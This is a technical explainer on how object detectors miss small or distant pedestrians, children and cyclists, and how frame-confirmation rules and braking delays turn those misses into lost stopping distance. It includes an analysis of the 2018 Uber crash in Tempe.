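Feifel and colleagues compared how often detectors missed pedestrians nearer and farther than 22 metres. They estimate that an automatic braking system needs this distance at 30 km/h on a slippery road, including safety margins. They used clearly visible pedestrians from CityPersons, a set of street images mainly from German cities. Depending on the network design, the detectors missed an average of 3.8% to 5.2% of the 348 nearer pedestrians and 9.0% to 12.4% of the 1,269 farther ones. Occlusion explains little of this difference, because the researchers had separated out the heavily hidden people.

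These averages cover nine thresholds, which allow between one false box per 100 images and one per image. At 30 frames a second, even the strictest threshold allows 18 false boxes a minute. A production system therefore has to use a higher threshold, which raises the miss rate, or filter out false boxes over several frames.

The study applied its 22-metre dividing line as a height in the image of about 190 pixels, which matches a 1.7 m pedestrian at that distance. A 1.15 m child 20 metres away is about 140 pixels tall in these images and so falls into the farther group. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult is 190 pixels tall at 9 metres, so pedestrians with the same pixel heights as much of the study's farther group would be at close or middle range. The miss rate is roughly twice as high in the farther group, but the study does not show how it rises beyond 22 metres.

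Heavily shrinking images can make a detector miss most pedestrians, as a test from August 2026 shows. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) ran YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a widely used detector, on front-camera images from the Zenseact Open Dataset at an input size of 640 pixels and a threshold of 0.25. It missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in a random sample of 200 images. At the same threshold, YOLOv12-S missed 19.8% in the EuroCity Persons test, which excluded everyone of 60 pixels or less.

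Geometry probably accounts for much of the difference. Shrinking these images to 640 pixels cuts the focal length near the centre from about 1,840 pixels to about 306. An adult must then be within 18 metres to appear 30 pixels tall, and is only 11 pixels tall at 50 metres. Hüger warns against treating the result as a measure of the detector's robustness, because the study aimed to compare ways of choosing test images. The miss rate was lower, at 87.3%, in images chosen for their risk, although 83% of them were tagged for small pedestrians. The tags came from boxes drawn by a detector, so the selection favoured images in which that detector had already found someone.

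### Children

Real street images rarely show a child and an adult in the same place and light, so Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) used the driving simulator Carla in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*. They filled a virtual town with one type of pedestrian at a time, drove a car through it and collected about 1,000 images per run. They then ran DETR, a transformer-based detector trained on COCO photographs, on these images.

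Most of the distant pedestrians received lower confidence scores, and DETR was worst at detecting small bodies, meaning children. In clear air, the largest gap in recall between body sizes was 9.45 percentage points, compared with 4.71 between genders. Among pedestrians close to the car, the gap in confidence between children and adults disappeared.

This suggests that the detector has difficulty with children only when they appear small. But the study's distance groups are COCO's size bands, so "close" means that the box covers more than 96 × 96 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child appears that large only within 6 metres, less than half a second before impact at 50 km/h. The gap therefore disappears too late to help much with braking.

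The grouping also makes the remaining gap between children and adults hard to interpret, because each band is wide enough that the children in it may still have smaller boxes than the adults. Children's proportions or their scarcity in the training photographs could also contribute. The average confidence excludes pedestrians that DETR missed. The pedestrians were computer-generated, with only three models for each body size.

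Detectors also missed children more often than adults in tests on real images. In a 2019 study by Brandao, cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, methods that predate modern deep networks overlooked children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. A 2023 study by Li and others, cited by Pathiraja and colleagues, found more missed children with YOLO and an early relative of Faster R-CNN. At the same distance, the 1.15 m child is only two-thirds as tall in the image as the 1.75 m adult, so size alone could produce this kind of difference. The newer tests with YOLOv12 and YOLOv8n did not score children separately.

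### Occlusion, light and posture

Distant pedestrians are often partly hidden as well as small, so a miss rate by distance mixes the two effects. In the KITTI driving images, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. The hidden pedestrians were only slightly farther away, at an average of 16.9 metres compared with 13.2. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult would be 133 pixels tall at 13.2 metres and 104 pixels tall at 16.9. Both heights are well above the sizes at which detection becomes unreliable, so occlusion must account for most of the ninefold increase in the miss rate.

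Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate was 21 percentage points higher on average when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 5 points higher for an eye, ear or nose. A parked car hides a child's lower body, the region that raised the miss rate most. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven detectors on pedestrians who were 0% to 99% hidden, and performance fell as more of the pedestrian was hidden. Partial occlusion is common, and Dollár and colleagues found that 70% of the pedestrians in their video were at least partly hidden in one or more frames.

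Posture has a smaller effect. Pedestrians with their legs together, as when waiting at a kerb, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than those in mid-stride. The miss rate for people seen from the side, a typical view of someone crossing the road, was 3.0 points higher than for people seen from the front and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from the back. These differences hardly changed when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only pedestrians over 110 pixels tall, so size doesn't explain them. They add to any disadvantage a pedestrian has from being small.

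Darkness and fog lower the contrast between a person and the background without changing how many pixels the person covers. Pathiraja and colleagues darkened real photographs step by step, and both recall and confidence fell for people of every skin tone. The people stayed the same size, so the whole decline came from the darkening.

In fog, a distant pedestrian looks fainter as well as smaller. Contrast falls exponentially with distance in uniform fog, so if half of it remains at 50 metres, a quarter remains at 100. In the simulator, confidence scores fell with distance and fell further as the fog thickened. Thick fog also caused the detector to report pedestrians that weren't there, with scores as high as 0.8, so a high threshold cannot remove every false alarm. A few such errors don't prove poor calibration, because one in five boxes with a score of 0.8 should be false even in a calibrated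 detector.

Thermal cameras also help separate the effect of contrast from that of size. Arbez and colleagues trained the same small detector on thermal and ordinary images of the same drives. The score for people was 0.60 with the thermal images and 0.51 with the ordinary ones, although the ordinary images had twice as many pixels in each direction. The comparison is inexact because annotators labelled the two sets separately and marked only the people visible in each. Still, a warm person who stands out in a thermal image can be easier to detect than someone who appears larger in an ordinary image but wears dark clothes against a dark wall.

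### Cyclists

The clearest published scores by box size are for cyclists, but the evidence is old and limited. In *On the safety of vulnerable road users by cyclist orientation detection*, García-Venegas, Mercado-Ravell and Carballo-Monsivais (2020) trained seven detectors on images of 12,075 cyclists, mostly from streets and sports events in the Mexican state of Zacatecas. They scored the detectors by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cyclists found with the share of predicted boxes that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. The table shows the scores of four of the detectors and their speeds on a laptop with a graphics processor.

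| Detector | Large | Medium | Small | Images per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet V2 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception V2 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 8.9 |
| SSD, Inception V2 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 33.7 |
| SSD, MobileNet V2 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 47.1 |

All the detectors did worse on smaller cyclists, and the fast ones lost the most accuracy. Both versions of SSD could process images as fast as a normal camera records them, but they found almost no small cyclists. The most accurate detector processed fewer than two images a second. These speeds are for 2020 hardware and networks, and newer detectors are faster and more accurate. The pattern still matters for a car with a limited computer, because a fast network may detect nearby cyclists almost as well as a slower one but miss many more of the distant ones.

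The scores for small cyclists are much less certain than they look, because they probably come from only about eight of the roughly 2,400 cyclists in the test images. The recall figures for this group are all multiples of 1/80, as they would be if eight cyclists were each scored at ten minimum overlaps. The medium band is a better guide. The best detector's recall was 0.69 for medium cyclists, compared with 0.87 for large ones. Part of this decline comes from the strict overlap rules, because a box that is one or two pixels off loses a larger share of its overlap with a small cyclist than with a large one.

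A shortage of training examples is another possible cause. García-Venegas and colleagues collected mainly images in which cyclists appear large, and they expect more small examples to improve detection at a distance. Cyclists are also rarer than pedestrians in most driving datasets. The daytime images in EuroCity Persons contain 183,004 pedestrians and 18,216 riders, a group that includes motorcyclists. The night images contain 35,309 pedestrians and 1,564 riders, or about one rider for every 23 pedestrians. A network trained on such images is trained on few examples of distant cyclists in the dark.

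These cyclist scores are based on size and don't give a detection range in metres. By the geometry above, the small band begins at 30 metres for a cyclist ahead in the same lane and at 58 metres for one crossing. The scores therefore suggest that a crossing cyclist is detected earlier, if the detector handles both views equally well. The study did not compare how well it handles the two views at the same distance.

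### Cars

Cars have an advantage over people in detection because they cover more pixels at the same distance and dominate the training data. The largest training set in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Karbouj, Altenbuchner and Krüger, 2026) contained 32,065 cars, 19,087 pedestrians and 6,127 trucks. Trucks are usually larger than cars but were much rarer in this set, so comparing the two could help separate the effect of size from that of frequency, but the study's main scores combine all three classes.

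Those combined scores can also hide differences in how well detectors find distant objects. On 500 real street images, recall was 55.7% for YOLOv5 and 41.6% for Faster R-CNN, yet Karbouj and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN did better on small, distant objects. A buyer who chose the detector with the higher overall recall might therefore get the one that finds distant road users later. Training with images of 800 × 800 pixels instead of 640 × 640 raised recall by only 1.5 percentage points for YOLOv5 and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN. These are averages over objects of all sizes, so the gain for the smallest could be larger.

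*PaniCar* (2025) measured detection confidence for one car at distances from 3 to 30 metres. The average score peaked at 10 metres and fell on either side. But the car had flashing emergency lights on its roof, which saturated the image at close range and hid the car at longer distances. The scores therefore reflect glare more than size and provide little evidence about an ordinary car.

Results in metres are more common for lidar. *A2RL Vmax* (Klemp, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) reports that lidar detectors generally aim for high accuracy within 50 to 80 metres, because the labels in most datasets reach no farther. The best detectors do considerably worse on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with a longer range. In recordings of race cars, most targets beyond 80 metres returned fewer than 100 laser points, and some at 200 metres returned as few as 10. Lidar therefore has its own small-object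 problem, and its ranges cannot be used as estimates of a camera's. A car at 100 km/h covers 80 metres, the limit of many datasets, in 2.9 seconds.

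## How repeated detections become a confirmed object

Miss rates describe single images, but a car's camera takes about 30 images a second. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find them in the next, so braking depends on how long the misses last. Let p be the per-frame detection probability. If p stays the same and the frames are independent of each other, the mean number of frames missed before the first detection is

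1/p − 1

The average delay before the first detection is 0.1 frames at p = 0.9, one frame at p = 0.5 and 2.3 frames at p = 0.3. Even at p = 0.3, a car at 50 km/h travels only 1.1 metres in that time. If a single detection were enough to trigger braking, a low p would delay it only slightly.

Confirmation costs much more. Suppose the system treats an object as real after three detections in a row. The detector first needs a run of two, and then a detection in the very next frame. If that frame is a miss, the count returns to zero. Writing E₂ and E₃ for the mean number of frames needed for runs of two and three, E₃ = E₂ + 1 + (1 − p)E₃, so E₃ = (E₂ + 1)/p. Starting from E₁ = 1/p, this gives

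E₃ = 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ = (1 − p³)/((1 − p)p³)

The formula counts every frame up to and including the third detection. The table converts this count to time at 30 frames a second and distance at 50 km/h.

| p | Mean wait for three in a row | Time | Distance | Confirmed within 1 second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.7 frames | 0.12 s | 1.7 m | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 14 frames | 0.47 s | 6.5 m | 91% |
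| 0.3 | 51 frames | 1.7 s | 24 m | 44% |

When p falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the detector finds the object a third as often, but confirmation takes 14 times as long.

The confidence threshold affects this wait because it changes p. In the EuroCity Persons test by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, YOLOv12-X found 81% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 49% at 0.75. If those were the per-frame probabilities for one pedestrian, three detections in a row would take 4.6 frames on average at the lower threshold and 15 at the higher one. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 5 metres in the extra time.

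### Where the formulas go wrong

Misses in successive frames are correlated because two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. A dark coat or a lamp post that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause a miss in the next.

An average p also hides differences between pedestrians. Suppose a detector has a p of 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half. The average p is 0.5, for which the formula gives a wait of 14 frames. But confirmation takes 3.7 frames on average for the first half and 1,110 for the second, so the true mean is about 557. A detector with a good average p can therefore fail to confirm some pedestrians before the car reaches them.

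The formula can also overestimate the wait when the car is approaching the object, because p rises as the object gets larger in the image. In the running example, a child 56 metres away is 21 pixels tall. Confirmation would take 1.7 seconds at p = 0.3, and by then the car is 32 metres away and the child is 36 pixels tall. The detector would probably have confirmed the child sooner, because p would have risen during that time.

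### Rules that tolerate a few misses

Many trackers confirm an object after M detections in the last N frames. With three detections required in the last five frames, confirmation takes an average of 3.3 frames if the probability of detection in each frame, p, is 0.9, 7.3 frames if it is 0.5 and 18 frames if it is 0.3. At p = 0.3, the car travels an average of 8.5 metres before confirmation, compared with 24 metres when the three detections must be consecutive.

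If false boxes are rare and random, the more tolerant three-out-of-five rule produces about six times as many false confirmations as three in a row, because a new false box can combine with false boxes in any of the six possible pairs of the previous four frames. Suppose a false box appears at one spot in the car's path in one frame out of 100. Without any confirmation, there would be 1,080 false alarms an hour. Requiring three in a row would reduce this to about one every nine hours, and requiring three out of five to about one every hour and a half.

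These figures overstate how well both rules work, because false boxes also tend to appear in consecutive frames. A post that resembles a pedestrian in one frame usually resembles one in the next, so counting frames can't remove that false detection.

Some trackers require a minimum track age as well as a minimum number of detections. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track once it is at least 0.5 seconds old and has at least five detections. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian with a p of 0.9 is detected five times in about 0.2 seconds, but the tracker still can't confirm the track until it is 0.5 seconds old. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second.

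The same tracker deletes an unconfirmed track after 0.2 seconds without a detection, or seven misses in a row at 30 frames a second. After a detection, the chance of seven straight misses is 8% at p = 0.3 and 48% at p = 0.1, so the tracker may repeatedly delete a very faint object's track and have to start a new one. It keeps a confirmed track for 0.5 seconds without a detection.

A second sensor can provide the confirmation instead. *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a tracker that starts a tentative track only from a combined camera and lidar detection and discards new objects that only one sensor detects. This removes many false alarms but lowers the chance of starting a track. If the camera detects a distant child in 30% of frames and the lidar in 50%, and their misses are independent, both detect the child in 15% of frames. The track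 then starts after 6.7 frames on average, compared with 3.3 for the camera alone.

A high score can also replace repeated detections. The lidar tracker in *TrajectoryFormer* (2023) starts a track from a box whose score exceeds a threshold. With one detector, this threshold is 0.72 for pedestrians and 0.8 for vehicles and cyclists on one driving dataset, but 0.2 for every class on another. A given score therefore has no fixed meaning, even for the same type of detector.

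By contrast, the roadside system in *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* keeps every detection box with a score of at least 0.1. This lets it find more small and partly hidden people, and it leaves the tracking and decision stages to remove false alarms. It also keeps a lost track for up to 10 seconds by assuming the person continues at the same speed. A few missed detections therefore don't end a pedestrian's track, but the predicted position becomes less reliable the longer the person goes undetected.

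### Quickest change detection

Counting rules discard information, because a box with a score of 0.9 counts the same as one with 0.3, and a miss counts the same whether the object is large or tiny. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, replaces the count with a running total of evidence. It treats an object's appearance as a change in a stream of data, and its methods are designed to minimize the average delay for a given false alarm rate.

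The standard method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After every frame, it updates a total W:

new W = max(0, old W + log(p₁/p₀))

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the detector's output with and without the object present. The system declares a detection when W exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. W never falls below zero, so a long stretch of empty road does not delay the detection of a pedestrian who then appears.

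Suppose the detector reports a box at a given spot in 30% of frames when a distant child is there and in 1% when nobody is. Each detection adds ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.4, to the total, and each miss subtracts only 0.35. With a threshold of 9, three detections are enough to confirm the child even with three misses among them. For a nearby adult detected in 90% of frames, a miss would subtract 2.3, because it would be much stronger evidence that nobody was there. A rule that requires three detections in a row ignores this difference and restarts the count after every miss.

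Lao and Sundaramoorthi applied this theory to bounding boxes from ordinary detectors. Their software predicts where each possible object will appear next, assuming nearly constant motion in the image, and adds up the class probabilities of the boxes near that position. They tested it on 21 KITTI road videos containing 917 labelled cars, vans, bicycles and pedestrians. The software had a shorter average delay than the same detector used one frame at a time, for every detector they tried and at every false alarm rate.

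Combining frames can make detection faster, even though confirmation normally adds delay. A system that relies on single frames needs a high confidence threshold to limit false alarms, and this threshold discards the low-confidence boxes that the detector produces early on. Several of these boxes together may provide enough evidence before the detector produces one high-confidence box.

Consistency from frame to frame also affects delay. Lao and Sundaramoorthi found that two versions of the SSD detector, SSD300 and SSD512, had almost identical delays when used one frame at a time. When they accumulated evidence across frames, SSD512 had a shorter delay than SSD300, which they attribute to its more consistent detections.

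The guarantee of minimum delay depends on assumptions that road video only partly meets. The calculation treats the frames along an object's path as independent, and the version fast enough for live use is an approximation. The experiment also measured false alarms as a share of all declared detections, which doesn't give the number per hour of driving that a carmaker needs to know.

*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses a related test to detect when a tracker has lost its object. Most failures were detected after a short delay, but the delay could be longer for slow-moving objects because the evidence built up more gradually.

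### Delays measured on video

Mao and colleagues measured the delay before an object's first detection, without any confirmation rule. Their 120 clips came from a general video collection and contained 666 objects, including 196 cars and 64 bicycles, but also birds, dogs and monkeys.

A detector could achieve zero delay by drawing boxes everywhere, so the researchers compared detectors at fixed levels of false alarms. They adjusted the confidence threshold until there were 0.1 false boxes for every real object, counting an object once in each frame. They then repeated the measurement at ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. At each level they averaged the delay, D, over all objects, counting anything above 30 frames as 30. They converted D to an implied per-frame probability, 1/(D + 1), averaged the six probabilities and converted the result back to frames:

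average delay = 1/(mean p) − 1

They controlled the ratio of false boxes rather than precision, the share of boxes that are correct, because precision can be misleading. If a detector gives higher confidence scores to objects that have been in view for some time, its precision rises. It can then use a lower threshold and appear to detect new objects sooner, although its early detections have not improved.

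Averaging probabilities gives short delays more weight. Mao and colleagues argue that the difference between delays of 0 and 1 frames matters more than that between 14 and 15. This is debatable for a car, which at 50 km/h travels 0.46 metres in every frame.

The table shows the average delay in frames for the Faster R-CNN detector, by the length of the object's shorter side. The last row gives the detector's average precision. The network fits a box to an object by starting from a reference box and adjusting it, and the number of anchor scales is the number of different sizes of reference box.

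| Shorter side | 2 anchor scales | 3 anchor scales | 4 anchor scales | 5 anchor scales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 pixels | 15.9 | 13.5 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| 40 to 100 pixels | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 100 pixels or more | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| All objects | 9.9 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Average precision | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.568 |

With three scales, the delays were 13.5, 9.1 and 6.2 frames. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 6, 4 and 3 metres in those times. Adding a smaller fourth scale cut the delay for small objects by 2.2 frames, or 1 metre, while average precision hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the smaller scale helped because objects are usually smallest in their first few frames. A fifth scale brought no further gain.

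For a standing person, the shorter side is the width. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the adult is under 40 pixels wide beyond 12.5 metres and the child beyond 8 metres. The shorter side of a car seen from behind falls below 40 pixels only beyond 36 metres. A pedestrian is therefore in the size band with the longest delays for almost the whole approach.

Average precision barely changes when objects are detected late. When the researchers deleted the first five detections of every object, average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. As described earlier, combining image features from several frames lengthened the delay. This happened in each third of the clips and in a second set of videos, so the result does not depend on a few unusual objects.

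The 30-frame cap makes these averages understate the delay for the hardest objects. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN took more than 100 frames to find 3.6% of the objects, whereas a constant p would give 0.4%. At 50 km/h, a car travels 46 metres in 100 frames. The researchers' examples of objects with the longest delays were blurred, largely hidden or very low in resolution.

The false alarm levels are also far too lenient for automatic braking. Even the strictest allows one false box for every ten correct labels, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

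Delays are somewhat shorter in driving video. In *CaTDet* (2019), Mao, Kong and Dally measured delays for cars and pedestrians in KITTI, which has 10 frames a second. They used an average precision level of 80%, meaning one box in five was false, which is still far too many for a braking system. At that level, Faster R-CNN took 2.6 frames to detect objects of moderate difficulty and 3.3 when harder ones were included. That is 0.26 and 0.33 seconds, or 3.6 and 4.6 metres of travel at 50 km/h. Pedestrians were harder to detect than cars, which the researchers attribute to their smaller boxes.

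Comparable delay figures for detectors from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The review *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists accuracy, frames per second and processing time per frame as the usual measures. *CorrDiff* (2025) presents a "delay-aware" detector, but the term refers to computation and communication delay, not the wait for a first detection.

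### Measuring whether detection comes in time

A ten-frame delay in detection may do no harm at 150 metres but can cause a crash at 20 metres, so the number of frames alone does not show whether a car can still stop. In *Object Detection in Real-Time Systems*, Sobti, Arora and Balakrishnan therefore counted how many people a detector found before each person came within a set distance. They used six videos of pedestrians at 15 frames a second, with the image row at the bottom of each person's box as a proxy for distance.

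When every detector processed every frame, those with higher average precision found more people at all distances. The ranking changed on real hardware, where slow detectors had to skip frames. On a computer with a graphics card, the most accurate detector ran at only 0.86 frames a second. It found fewer people than two slightly less accurate detectors that ran at about 3 to 4 frames a second.

Sobti and colleagues counted a person as found after one box with an overlap of at least 0.3. A system that requires several detections would confirm people at shorter distances. False boxes were also disproportionately common far from the camera, where a braking system would most need confirmation.

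The *nuScenes* (2019) driving dataset includes a measure called track initialization duration, the time from the start of an object's track to its first detection. Another measures the longest gap in detection, because losing someone for several seconds is worse than losing them briefly several times. But the labels come only twice a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between them. They are too far apart to show most of the differences that Mao and colleagues measured.

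*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) includes detection time in an overall safety score. The delay is measured from when an object comes within the safety distance, which depends on how the object and the car are moving. A delay of up to 0.1 seconds carries no penalty. Beyond that, the score's time factor falls steadily, reaching zero when the delay equals the time the car needs to brake to a standstill. A car at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 2 seconds to stop, so a delay of 1 second roughly halves the factor.

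The time factor uses the average delay over all objects, with early detections counted as negative delays. Longer delays get double weight, but early detection of several cars could still partly offset the late detection of one child. A separate part of the score penalises critical objects while they remain undetected.

In a test on KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 vs. 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 vs. 0.48). Mean average precision, the usual accuracy score, can therefore favour a detector that does worse on the objects that matter most. Faster R-CNN wasn't necessarily slower to find objects, because the safety score combines several factors.

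Newer safety metrics focus more on the consequences of an error. *EPSM* (2025) weights errors by time to collision (TTC) and the likely severity of a crash. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its metric against the collision rate in a driving simulation. Such a simulation can capture the effect of a late detection even if the metric has no separate term for time.

### The Tempe crash

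Early detection does not help if the system keeps changing its interpretation of the object. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* lists eight radars, a lidar and ten cameras on the car, although some of the cameras were not in use. The crash is therefore evidence about confirmation and response, and only indirectly about camera detection.

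The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
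| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it treated a woman steadily crossing the road as a new, stationary object. Once it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict movement, it assumed she would travel along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each change erased the evidence the system had gathered, much as a miss does under a three-in-a-row rule.

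At 2.5 seconds before impact, the recorded speeds put the car about 48 metres from the point of impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. But the software did not classify the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The car travelled almost 19 metres in that second. By then the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

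The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving.

Kohli and Chadha (2018), in *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, ran several object detectors on the published dashcam video. YOLO and RetinaNet first detected the woman about 0.86 seconds before impact, and SSD only about 0.2 seconds before. These times are weak evidence of what a good automotive camera could have done, because the video was dark and of poor quality, and NTSB investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appeared in the recording.

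After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation with the crash data, the new version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact, at 88 metres, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was the company's own test on a crash it already knew about, and the software contained other changes. Uber reported no increase in false alarms on the road, but its test cars were by then driving at no more than 40 km/h.

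## How a late confirmation changes stopping distance and impact speed

A late detection lengthens a car's stopping distance but not its braking distance. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from a speed v takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so its braking distance is

v²/(2a)

This depends only on the speed and the deceleration. If t seconds pass between confirmation and braking, the car first covers vt metres at full speed, so its stopping distance is

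vt + v²/(2a)

If the pedestrian is d metres away at confirmation, the car has d − vt metres left in which to brake. To stop in that distance it needs a deceleration of

v²/(2(d − vt))

If the tyres and brakes can't deliver this, the car hits the pedestrian at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(d − vt))

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that can brake at 8 m/s² has a braking distance of 12.1 metres. If its detection system confirms a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and braking starts 0.3 seconds later, the car covers 4.2 metres before braking and stops 3.8 metres short of the pedestrian. If braking starts 0.8 seconds after confirmation, the car covers 11.1 metres first and hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h.

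| Time before braking | Road left | Deceleration needed to stop | Impact speed at 8 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 s | 15.8 m | 6.1 m/s² | Stops in time |
| 0.5 s | 13.1 m | 7.4 m/s² | Stops in time |
| 0.6 s | 11.7 m | 8.3 m/s² | 9 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 10.3 m | 9.4 m/s² | 19 km/h |
| 0.8 s | 8.9 m | 10.9 m/s² | 26 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 6.1 m | 15.8 m/s² | 35 km/h |
| 1.2 s | 3.3 m | 28.9 m/s² | 43 km/h |

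The car can wait at most 0.57 seconds before braking and still stop in time. Up to that point, extra delay only reduces the gap left when the car stops. Beyond it, the impact speed rises steeply at first and then more slowly. A car that starts braking s seconds too late hits at √(2avs), up to its original speed, where v is the original speed and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h and 8 m/s², braking a tenth of a second too late leads to an impact at 17 km/h, and two tenths to one at 24 km/h. The first tenth adds the most because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. It loses the last 17 km/h in the final 1.4 metres, which is the distance it covers in a tenth of a second at 50 km/h.

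These figures assume that the pedestrian stands still. Braking also makes the car arrive later, which may give a walking pedestrian time to get out of the way. With a detection delay of 0.6 seconds, the car arrives 0.58 seconds later than it would without braking, and a person walking at 5 km/h covers 0.8 metres in that time. With a detection delay of 0.8 seconds, the extra time is enough to walk only 0.3 metres.

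### Brakes need time to build up

The brakes themselves add a delay. In the pedestrian crash simulations for *The Effect of P-AEB System Parameters*, Gruber, Kolk and colleagues (2019) assumed that deceleration starts 0.2 seconds after the brake command and then rises by 24.5 m/s² per second. It therefore takes another 0.33 seconds to reach 8 m/s². This gradual rise lengthens the stopping distance by about as much as driving for half that time without braking. Together, the two delays are equivalent to 0.36 seconds without braking, which adds 5.0 metres at 50 km/h.

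The 0.3-second case above is optimistic, because the brakes alone take longer than that. The car in the example has 0.57 seconds available. Subtracting the brakes' delay leaves 0.21 seconds for everything between confirmation and the brake command.

Heavier vehicles can take even longer to build up braking force. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) models a city bus whose requested deceleration rises from 0.5 to 5 m/s² over one second. The brakes lag the request by about 0.2 seconds. Together, these delays add roughly as much stopping distance as 0.65 seconds without braking, or 9 metres at 50 km/h.

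Gruber and colleagues tested two rates of braking build-up and two maximum decelerations on 50 reconstructed Austrian crashes. Their simulated AEB triggered once the pedestrian had been in view for 150 ms and the time to collision had fallen to 1 second. The standard brakes, which reached 0.8 g, avoided 9 of the 50 crashes. Raising the maximum to 1.1 g alone avoided 14, and a faster build-up of 35 m/s² per second alone avoided 11. Both changes together avoided 20 and reduced the mean collision speed from 29.4 to 19.6 km/h, counting avoided crashes as zero.

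The formulas above explain most of this gain. With a TTC limit of 1 second, the standard brakes can stop a car on a dry road only from speeds up to about 36 km/h, and the best brakes from up to about 50 km/h. The cars in the Austrian crashes were travelling at 50 km/h on average beforehand. The German crashes had an average of 35.5 km/h, and the standard brakes avoided 39.5% of them. The simulated sensor detected any unobstructed pedestrian within 80 metres equally well, so these results show the effect of late triggering and brake build-up but not of small object size.

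### The cost of a delay at different speeds

Deceleration depends on the road surface. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026) gives friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Multiplying the coefficient by 9.8 gives the maximum deceleration in m/s². The tables below use 8 m/s² for a dry road, slightly above the 7.8 m/s² that a coefficient of 0.80 allows, and 5 m/s² for a wet road, which requires a coefficient of about 0.5.

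The first table gives the stopping distance with brake build-up but no other delay, and the distance that each further delay adds.

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road | 0.1 s adds | 0.5 s adds | 1 s adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 7.3 m | 9.5 m | 0.8 m | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 17.1 m | 23.5 m | 1.4 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 70 km/h | 30.7 m | 43.7 m | 1.9 m | 9.7 m | 19.4 m |
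| 100 km/h | 58.3 m | 85.5 m | 2.8 m | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |

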